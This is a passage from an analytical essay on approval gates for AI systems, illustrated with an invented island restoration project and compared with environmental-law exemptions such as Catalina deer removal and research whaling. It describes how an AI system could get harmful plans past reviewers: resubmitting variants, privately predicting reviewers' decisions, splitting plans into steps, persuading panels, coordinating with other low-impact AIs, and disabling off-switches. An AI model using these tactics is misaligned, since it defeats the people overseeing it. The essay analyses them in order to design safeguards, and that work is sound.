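Reviewers cannot examine every effect of every plan, so the system needs a way to choose which effects to ask about. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, particularly when the task reward and the penalty conflict. Arbital similarly proposes listing a plan's large effects in order of size for the operators to check.

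A two-sided measure does less harm when it triggers a question than when it imposes a penalty. If it flags the rescue of the seabirds, the managers have to answer a question, but they can still approve the rescue. The threshold still matters, because at 0.4 the system would ask about removing the rats (a deviation of 0.5) but not about depopulation (0.375).

Zhang, Durfee and Singh give a more exact method in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). They describe the world as a set of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The system starts with some features it may change and others it must not. It treats the rest as off limits until a person says otherwise, and looks for the best plan within those limits.

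In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot first works out which features could matter. It doesn't ask about a box that no sensible route would disturb, whatever permissions it had. Asking about everything else would be "unbearably tedious" for the user, so the robot may ask only once, about at most k features.

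It chooses them by regret. Let u(Q, C) be the most reward the robot can earn after asking about the features in Q, if C is the set that the person would really allow it to change. Then:

maximum regret of Q = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

The maximum covers every other question Q′ of the same size and every possible C. It is the most the robot could lose by asking Q instead of a better question. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

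Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 random layouts of a small gridworld with ten carpets. Their algorithm always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret, and it needed much less computation than checking every question. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when the robot could ask about only four of ten relevant carpets. A faster, approximate version of the algorithm might ask less useful questions, but it would not make the robot less safe, because the robot changes nothing without permission.

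Regret depends on the system's own reward, however, so the system may ask the managers the wrong question. Suppose a suffering-minimising system on the island needs permission to eliminate the rats or the lizards and may ask about only one of them. Permission is worth 3 to the system for the lizards and 1 for the rats. Its maximum regret is therefore 3 if it asks about the rats and 1 if it asks about the lizards, so it asks about the lizards. The managers refuse, which protects the lizards, but the system can't then ask about the rats, and the seabirds die out.

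The robot also starts with a complete model of its world, so it can predict which features each action will change. No system has such a model of an ecosystem. A system that fails to predict that gulls will eat the poisoned rats won't ask about the gulls.

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has one safe plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case in which the robot has none. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the person that it cannot reach the goal safely.

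The order of the questions affects how many the system needs to ask. One of their small examples fits the island if the system has two ways to clear the rats, one that also kills some seabirds and one that puts the lizards in cages for a while. Suppose the managers have a 50% chance of agreeing to kill rats and a 60% chance of agreeing to each of the other effects. Asking about the rats first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when starting with the likelier permissions, because both plans require killing rats and a refusal rules out both.

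Each question can also have more than two answers. For example, the managers might let the system cage the lizards if it releases them later. Zhang and colleagues allow for such conditions, as with a door that the robot may open if it closes the door again. But finer distinctions give the system more cases to plan for, in the worst case as many as there are possible states of the world.

Commercial AI models already work under a looser version of these ideas. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant should also control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds to reduce the harm from mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that in some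 tasks, models are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

Under guidance like this, the model has to judge which side effects to ask people about. That is reasonable for office work, where constant questions would make the model useless, but risky for sterilising animals, because people would never hear about an effect the model wrongly considered minor. Ecological work would need a stricter rule that makes the system request approval before every irreversible step, however confident it is.

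### One approved effect from two cautious systems

Armstrong tried to get a large approved effect without lifting the penalty at all. In his asteroid example, a single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, so he divided the job between two AIs, which Armstrong and Levinstein call Alice and Bob.

Alice supplies the x-coordinate for aiming the laser at the asteroid, and Bob supplies the y-coordinate. Alice's reward and penalty apply only to worlds in which Bob is switched off. In those worlds, the laser has no correct y-coordinate and will miss, so giving the correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing. Alice gives it and incurs almost no penalty. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. In fact both are almost certainly on, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid. If either tried something else, such as taking over a power station, it would have a large impact even with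 the other switched off, so the penalty would still discourage it.

Armstrong then found that Alice could build a helper that gives the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something completely different if Bob is on. Her penalty covers only worlds in which Bob is off, so it gives her no reason to avoid building such a helper, even though Bob is on in the real world. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the same difficulty with a concept that counts as low-impact when the other system is off and starts a nuclear war when it is on. This concept looks artificial, but they found no easy way to write a rule that excludes such concepts and keeps natural ones.

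The design also fails if the systems can observe their surroundings. Once Alice sees evidence that Bob is on, she has to find another explanation for it, and her behaviour becomes hard to predict. This rules out most ecological uses. One system could choose the flight paths for a bait drop and another the dose, but clearing an island takes months of checking and correction, and the first dead rats would be evidence to each system that the other was on.

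### Repeated submissions

With an ordinary gate, safety depends on how often reviewers make mistakes and how many chances the system has to exploit them. Suppose reviewers wrongly pass 1% of ruinous plans. A ruinous plan that the system submits once then has a 1% chance of passing. If the system can submit 100 versions and the reviewers judge each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is:

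1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The chance reaches one half at 69 versions. Treating the verdicts as independent is pessimistic, since reviewers who remember the first version would probably recognise the second. If they gave every version the same verdict, the chance would stay at 1%. With real reviewers it would be somewhere in between, and closer to 63% in a large organisation that sends each version to a different panel.

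The number of submissions allowed also changes which project the system proposes. Suppose it must commit to one project, either removing the rats, which always passes and earns 1, or depopulation, which earns 5 if it passes. Depopulation has an expected reward of 0.05 with one submission, so the system proposes removing the rats. With 23 submissions, that expected reward rises to about 1.03, so the system proposes depopulation instead. If rejection carries no penalty and the system can switch projects afterwards, it has a reason to try depopulation first even with one submission.

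If the system can predict the reviewers' decisions, it can write 100 versions in private and submit only one that it expects them to approve. With perfect predictions, a ruinous plan again gets through about 63% of the time, even though the reviewers see only one proposal.

Approval is weaker evidence that a plan is good when the plan was chosen to win approval. If conservationists write a plan to save seabirds, its approval is useful evidence that it will save them. But when a system selects a plan because it will pass, approval mostly confirms that the system correctly predicted the reviewers' decision. To avoid this, according to Arbital, the system would have to be designed so that getting people to permit its plans' effects is not one of its goals, and so that it does not look for effects they would permit by mistake. Nobody has a reliable way to build that into a system that earns reward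 only when its plans go ahead.

Splitting a plan into small steps has a similar effect. Suppose reviewers would approve a full depopulation plan 1% of the time, but the system presents it as ten steps, each of which they would approve 95% of the time. All ten would then pass about 60% of the time. Steps can also be too small to need approval. If the rule covers only steps that remove more than 5% of the current lizards, the system could remove 5% every month. Leaving births aside, fewer than half the lizards would remain after 14 months and fewer than 5% after five years. Applying the rule to the total change since the first step would bring these removals under review.

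Several systems could divide a plan between them in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many low-impact AIs might have a large impact together, and Arbital describes a case in which even the sum of their measured impacts is close to zero. Two systems have the same task, and each would take over if the other stopped. Each therefore predicts that the lizards will be sterilised whether or not it acts, so its own deviation from the inaction baseline is almost nothing. A gate for the island would have to measure the combined effect of every system working there.

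### Persuading the reviewers

The penalty needs to exempt the proposal itself. If a convincing proposal counted as an impact, the penalty would discourage the system from ever making one. Armstrong and Levinstein consider exempting an AI's messages and point out that the messages can then be very dangerous, since the penalty restricts everything except their content.

The danger of letting people approve exceptions depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the conversations, an AI system or a human tried to change a person's mind about a UK policy question. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had picked the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points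 on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

Those percentages give a rough idea of how a persuasive system could sway a panel. Suppose five reviewers all oppose a plan and the system has an independent 48% chance of changing each one's mind. It then wins a majority 46% of the time but convinces all five only 2.5% of the time. Requiring unanimity would therefore be a considerable safeguard, though it would also let one stubborn reviewer block a good plan. Trained reviewers may be harder to persuade than paid survey participants, and in the study the AI's advantage over humans was somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the issue.

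The experiments also suggest that limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies could reduce the problem. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A gate could set the same limits on a system's arguments, or allow only one short written case with no conversation.

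Accuracy is harder to protect. In the experiments, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that a persuader had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Someone other than the persuaded reviewer therefore has to check the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it.

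When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A second vote after a pause, with no further contact with the system, could let reviewers reverse some approvals they would otherwise regret. The study does not show how quickly the effect faded, so we can't infer from it how short the pause could be.

### What careful reviewers can still miss

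A panel that nobody has manipulated may still approve a harmful plan because it cannot foresee the effects. Ecologists could not agree on why Macquarie Island lost its vegetation even afterwards, so reviewers would have had little chance of predicting the loss. A panel's decision can be no better than the forecast it receives, and its approval could make managers more confident than the forecast justifies.

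Plans can also change after approval, as the bait drop on Rat Island did. In 2026, developers reported several cases of AI agents exceeding what people had authorised, so managers cannot assume that a system will stop where its permission ends. Monitors need to be able to halt the work without the system's cooperation, and no approval should lift the penalty for disabling the off-switch or taking control of the bait store.

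The people who decide are rarely the only ones affected. A gene drive in mosquitoes could spread across a border within a few generations, and neighbouring countries would live with the result without having voted on it. The managers can invite other governments to take part, but animals can't take part, so someone has to speak for them, and the choice of spokesperson may settle the outcome. A reviewer who believes that most wild lives contain more suffering than enjoyment could approve depopulation without any deception or mistake, so choosing the reviewers also means choosing a standard of harm.

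Reviews also take time, which matters most when a disease is spreading. If suppressing mosquitoes would prevent a tenth of the 600,000 or so deaths from malaria each year, each month of delay would result in about 5,000 more deaths, or 30,000 over a six-month review. The review would still be worthwhile if it had, say, a 5% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people. But a panel that hears mainly about the dangers of acting will tend to take too long, because nobody can identify the particular people who died because of the delay.

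### Ways to strengthen the gate

Several changes would make a gate harder to exploit, although each also blocks or delays some good plans.

One safeguard is to get forecasts from people who gain nothing from approval. If two panels each wrongly pass 1% of ruinous plans and make their mistakes independently, both pass the same ruinous plan 0.01% of the time. Over 100 ruinous submissions, requiring both panels to approve lowers the chance that at least one gets through from 63% to about 1%. This works only if the second panel has its own data and models. If both panels rely on the system's forecast, an error in that forecast can mislead both. Adding a panel also blocks more good plans. If each panel independently passes 90% of them, only 81% pass both.

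Staged trials rely less on forecasts. Managers could approve one small islet, wait for the results and then decide about the main island. They would need to choose their measurements carefully. A sterilised lizard population looks much like a healthy one in the first year, so counting adults would miss the problem, but counting hatchlings would reveal it in one breeding season.

Trials are safer when people can stop them without much lasting harm. Arbital calls a plan abortable if stopping it partway through leaves little overall impact. Contraceptive vaccines, which usually wear off, and releases of sterile flies both come close. Poisoning rats fits less well, because a half-finished eradication kills many rats without helping the seabirds. The managers would do better to watch for trouble on the first islet than to rely on stopping a full eradication in the middle.

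A ban on resubmission would stop the system from submitting 100 versions of a plan, provided that it covers the project and not just the wording. Otherwise the system could rename depopulation as a fertility programme and resubmit it. A strict ban would also block good plans that had one fixable fault, so people should decide whether and how to revise a rejected plan. The ban would not stop the system from privately testing versions against its own model of the reviewers. To limit this, managers could draw up the options themselves and have the system forecast their effects, but they would miss good ideas that only the system would have had.

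The last safeguard is for the managers to rule in advance that no vote can allow the system to reduce any native population living freely on the island by more than half, or to sterilise more than half of it. Depopulation would then stay forbidden however often the system proposed it and however well it argued. Like any list of forbidden effects, this one could have gaps, and the system would look for them, so the list works better as a backstop to the penalty than as a replacement for it. It would also forbid some good plans. The managers could not keep all the lizards in cages for a few weeks while the poison was on the ground, unless they had made an exception for temporary captivity and set a date by which the system had to release every lizard.

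## How exemptions work in environmental law

Governments already use something like an approval gate. Environmental laws require agencies to study large projects before approving them. This slows restoration projects as well as harmful ones, so lawmakers exempt some projects they expect to do good. The record of these exemptions shows what can happen when the people who want a project also describe it to the reviewers.

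### The cost of reviewing every large change

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their decisions. Projects with significant effects need an environmental impact statement, the longest kind of review. Projects whose effects may or may not be significant get a shorter environmental assessment, and a categorical exclusion exempts types of project that normally have no significant effect. From 1978 to 2020, federal regulations allowed an effect to count as significant even if the agency thought it beneficial on balance, so in this respect the review requirement worked like a two-sided measure.

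Much of the evidence on delay comes from national forests, where managers thin trees or light small, controlled fires to remove fuel that would feed larger ones. Sutherland and Edwards (2022), in *Does Environmental Review Worsen the Wildfire Crisis?*, measured how long this work takes to begin. When a project needed an impact statement, controlled burns started after 7.2 years on average and mechanical thinning after 5.3 years, according to Pitchstone Waters' *How Environmental Red Tape Inflames Wildfire Risk*. But thinning took 2.9 years to start even under a categorical exclusion, according to California Insider. The longer review can therefore account for at most 2.4 of the 5.3 years, and probably less, because projects that need an impact statement tend to be larger and more disputed.

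Other researchers put more of the blame on agencies' limited resources. A University of Utah study of over 41,000 Forest Service decisions found that the median impact statement took 2.8 years and the median assessment 1.2 years. According to The Smokey Wire (2022), the study identified a lack of staff and expertise as the main cause of delay. Heller (2020), in *Forest Service*, reports similar conclusions from Forrest Fleischman of the University of Minnesota, who found that the Forest Service completes reviews faster than other federal agencies and that most of its projects go ahead without serious trouble. These figures predate recent changes to federal rules, including guidance on categorical exclusions that Missoula Current dates to April 2026.

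California officials Crowfoot and Garcia (2026) report in *Institutionalizing Cutting Green Tape Improvements* that the state's simplified water permit for large habitat restoration projects saved each applicant an average of 5.5 months and $25,730 in 2025, compared with ordinary procedures. The estimate comes from the government that runs the programme, but a saving of that size is plausible and small compared with the delays in the forests.

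### California's exemption for restoration

California has its own review law, the California Environmental Quality Act. In 2021 the state exempted restoration projects that meet four conditions, which the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Notice of Exemption* (2026) lists for one project:

- The project exclusively restores or protects native fish and wildlife and their habitat.
- Any other public benefits, such as recreation, are incidental.
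- The project brings lasting net benefits to climate resilience, biodiversity and the recovery of sensitive species, and includes continuing management to protect the environment.
- Any construction is solely for habitat restoration.

The agency responsible for the project first decides whether it meets the conditions for the exemption. The director of the Department of Fish and Wildlife must then agree and support that decision with substantial evidence and the best available science. The state encourages public consultation but doesn't require it, according to Maven's Notebook (2024).

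Crowfoot and Garcia count 83 exempt projects by January 2026. Most of the recent projects listed in the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *SERP Concurrences* restore marshes, meadows, forests and floodplains. The exemption expires in 2030 unless lawmakers renew it, which gives them a chance to examine how agencies have used it.

California's exemption for projects that are "exclusively" restoration has no size limit, unlike two of the state's other exemptions. One covers only restoration projects below a fixed acreage, and the California State Association of Counties (2025) knew of no litigation over its use in 15 years. The other, for wildfire prevention, applies to four named kinds of work, including fuel breaks 200 feet wide, according to Nevada County QWSG's *Permitting & Environmental Compliance Subcommittee*. Widths and acreages are easy to check, but deciding whether a project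 is "exclusively" restoration takes judgment. The absence of lawsuits does not prove that the acreage limit prevented misuse, because small projects also give people less to object to.

### The deer of Catalina Island

The best-known accusation of misuse concerns a project similar to the island example. The Los Angeles Times' *Killing of Catalina Island deer will go forward despite last-minute appeals* (2026) reports that people brought about 22 mule deer to Santa Catalina Island, off Los Angeles, for sport hunting in the late 1920s, and that the herd grew to roughly 2,000. The Catalina Island Conservancy, a nonprofit that manages 88% of the island, plans to remove every deer so that native plants can recover. Only six Catalina Island mountain-mahogany trees remain, and the species grows nowhere else. Mule deer are common on the mainland, so a charge for irreversible loss would favour removing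 the deer.

On 12 January 2026, the department's regional office asked for the director's agreement. The director's designee agreed on 27 January, and the office issued a ten-year permit three days later. Both signatures came from the same department, and the regional office based its findings on information from the Conservancy. A mistake in the Conservancy's forecast could therefore have misled both officials.

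The Conservancy expects removing the deer to reduce fire risk because they eat native shrubs, and grasses that ignite more easily grow in their place. Random Lengths News' *Hahn Denounces Ruling Permitting Catalina Deer Slaughtering* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles County fire chief warned that removing all the deer could increase the risk, because they also eat plants that would otherwise fuel a fire. Both effects could be real, with more fuel in the first years and vegetation that ignites less easily later.

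Hunting groups and a coalition that includes island residents sued. Safari Club International's *Verified First Amended Complaint & Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2026) argues that the project is not exclusively restoration, because it includes herbicide trials, disease monitoring and years of shooting. It quotes the project's plan, which describes removing the deer as a step that allows restoration to happen. The department treats the removal as part of the restoration. The same ambiguity would affect a permit to restore the invented island's seabirds, since killing rats is only a means to that end.

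The complaint also describes repeated attempts to get permission. In 2016, the department rejected a plan to eradicate the deer. The Conservancy applied again in 2023, withdrew that application in September 2025 and then applied for a different kind of permit. According to the department, the new plan used different methods in response to public objections and added more replanting. Under a strict ban on resubmission, the department could not have considered these changes.

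The Catalina Island Conservancy (2026) replied that its opponents were mainly concerned about losing their hunting and had filed the suit a day late. On 1 September a judge tentatively refused to pause the project. He reasoned that letting it begin would do no irreparable harm because the main eradication would not start until June 2027. The Conservancy did, however, plan to kill about 200 deer in the first phase. On 28 September a judge dismissed the claims against the project. The dismissal leaves the exemption in place but does not by itself show that the project met every condition, because a court can dismiss a late claim without deciding whether it is right.

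Officials also face pressure to approve restoration quickly. A month after the Catalina permit, Crowfoot and Garcia told state agencies not to let limited gaps in information or some risk stop important projects. That is a reasonable correction if reviewers have been considering only the dangers of acting, but it also makes the second signature a weaker safeguard when a project could do lasting damage.

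### Whaling for research

The international whaling convention of 1946 allows a government to permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and exempts whaling under such a permit from its other rules. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to stop commercial whaling. Japan objected to the ban, then withdrew its objection and soon afterwards began a research programme in the Antarctic. The programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with annual targets of 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

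Australia took Japan to court in 2010 over its Antarctic whaling programme. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice tested whether the programme involved scientific research and whether its design, including the use of killing, was reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The judges did not need to decide whether the research was important or what officials secretly wanted. As the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* explains, this let them avoid ruling on disputed science.

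JARPA II passed the first part of the test but failed the second. Japan had roughly doubled the number of minke whales it planned to kill without explaining why the research needed so many, and it had not studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. It killed only 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, yet it kept the same targets and claimed that the smaller catch could still give useful results. By the time of the judgment, the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed its objectives.

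The court voted 12 to 4 that the permits fell outside the exemption and ordered Japan to revoke them. Judge Abraham, one of the four dissenters, rejected the conclusion that the programme was not genuinely for research (International Court of Justice, 2014). The majority accepted that some of the data required dead whales and that selling the meat was compatible with research, but it objected to killing more whales than the programme's objectives could justify.

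The judgment narrowed the exemption but did not end it. Japan began a new Antarctic programme in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### Thinning or logging

Forest managers can cut the same trees to reduce fire risk and to sell wood, so environmental groups and the timber industry disagree about which cutting deserves an exemption. In 2003 the Forest Service created a categorical exclusion for projects with up to 1,000 acres of thinning and 4,500 acres of controlled burning, but it did not limit the total acreage across projects. The Sierra Club sued, and in 2007 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that the agency had not properly assessed the combined effects of many such projects.

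An older exclusion covers work to improve timber stands or wildlife habitat. It restricts herbicides and road building but sets no limit on area. When the Forest Service used it for a project in California's Los Padres National Forest, opponents argued that it did not cover commercial thinning, in which companies buy the felled trees. They worried that sales would encourage the agency to cut more large trees than fire safety required, without a full review. The agency argued that crowded trees need thinning whether or not anyone buys the wood. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the exclusion's wording covers commercial thinning.

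The whaling test would compare the amount of cutting with what fire safety requires, whether or not the wood is sold. This comparison is a better guide than a project's label because many projects have mixed purposes. In the Smokey Project, which went through an environmental assessment, commercial thinning made up 933 of about 7,000 acres, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*.

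Lawsuits can also use up the time that an exemption was meant to save. In Greenwire's *Study counters claim that NEPA hobbles projects* (2020), a representative of timber companies complained of a nine-year delay to a 4,500-acre project in Montana that had used an expedited process. But such lawsuits often have merit. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Forest Service won 10, lost 8 and settled 3 of the 21 completed lawsuits over fuel-reduction decisions made in fiscal years 2006 to 2008.

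### Exceptions for protected animals in Europe

The European Union's Habitats Directive bans the deliberate killing or capture of strictly protected species. Governments may grant an exception, called a derogation, on listed grounds such as public safety or preventing serious damage to livestock. They must also show that no satisfactory alternative exists and that the exception will not harm the species' conservation status. These conditions limit which methods a government can allow and on what scale.

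Lawmakers can avoid such conditions by moving a species to a weaker category. In May 2025 the European Parliament voted to lower the wolf's status from "strictly protected" to "protected", citing conflicts with livestock farming. Duquennoy's *Compassionate legislation* contrasts this with a 2023 report for the European Commission that found wolves' overall effect on livestock to be very small. Supporters could answer that a small average loss can still be serious for particular farmers. Either way, the reclassification made the narrow exception less important. An AI system could get the same result by persuading its managers to reclassify the lizards as pests.

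### Gene drives

Governments began writing rules for gene drives before anyone had released one. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, called for a precautionary approach. They agreed that each release should follow its own scientific risk assessment, with measures in place to manage the risks. They also agreed that developers should, where appropriate, seek the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect.

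Some conservationists instead want a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) narrowly rejected one and adopted a policy on synthetic biology that favours case-by-case assessment. The votes do not bind governments. A moratorium would resemble an impact penalty without exceptions and would block a gene drive against malaria mosquitoes along with reckless releases. Case-by-case assessment could permit the better projects, but it depends on regulators being able to judge an organism that nobody has released into the wild.

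Official approval may also not be final. Burkina Faso's regulators had approved Target Malaria's 2025 release, but the government halted the work anyway. The halt was effective because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive. Withdrawing permission for a drive that was already spreading might have achieved little.

### How far the analogy goes

The table compares four exemptions by the features that might keep them narrow.

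| Exemption | Named purpose | Limit on method or scale | Who approves | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California restoration | Only native wildlife and habitat | No limit on area | Responsible agency, then the state wildlife director | State courts |
| Research whaling | Scientific research | Set by the government issuing the permit | The same government | International court, more than eight years after JARPA II began |
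| US timber-stand improvement | Better timber or habitat | Limits on roads and herbicides, none on area | Forest Service | Federal courts |
| EU derogations | Listed grounds, such as serious damage | No satisfactory alternative; species' status must not suffer | National authorities | National and EU courts |

All of these exemptions name a purpose, so naming one was not enough to prevent the disputes. Research whaling had the weakest arrangement, because the government that wanted the whaling also set its limits and approved it. An outside court eventually corrected this by comparing the scale of the killing with its stated purpose. The four cases involve different laws and species, so they cannot show how much each feature contributes, but they support measurable limits and independent review more than careful wording.

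The same comparison of scale and purpose could help with an AI system. Suppose the island's managers let a system sample lizards for disease, and 50 blood samples would be enough. A plan to kill 500 lizards would fail the test whatever it was called, and nobody would have to work out the system's motives. But the purpose must be narrow, such as "restoring the seabird colony", because a purpose as broad as "ending suffering on the island" would justify sterilising every animal, which would do nothing to restore the colony.

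Legal review also depends on proposals arriving slowly. California approved its 83 restoration projects over a little more than four years, fewer than two a month. The Catalina exemption took 16 days from request to decision. At 16 days each, reviewing 1,000 proposals one after another would take about 44 years, and an AI system might write that many in a day. The managers would have to limit the number of proposals or use automated reviewers, whose decisions the system could then learn to predict.

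Lawyers describe projects to fit the wording of an exemption, but they can try only a few descriptions, and judges have time to examine each one. An AI system could try thousands of descriptions to satisfy a word like "exclusively". Rules for the system should therefore depend on quantities that people can measure without its help.

Review afterwards is the hardest feature to transfer. Australia's case lasted almost four years, and the whaling continued in the meantime. A system could sterilise the island's lizards before a court held its first hearing. Courts also depend on someone bringing a case. Hunters sued over Catalina's deer and Australia sued over the whales, but perhaps nobody would notice what had happened to lizards on a remote island. Officials may take care because losing in court would cost them money or damage their reputation, but a system has no such reason unless losing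 also lowers its reward.

The island's managers have one advantage over the court: they can keep the bait and the drones locked away until they have approved a plan, as long as the system has no other way to get them. The judges could order Japan to revoke its permits, but they had no ships to enforce the order.
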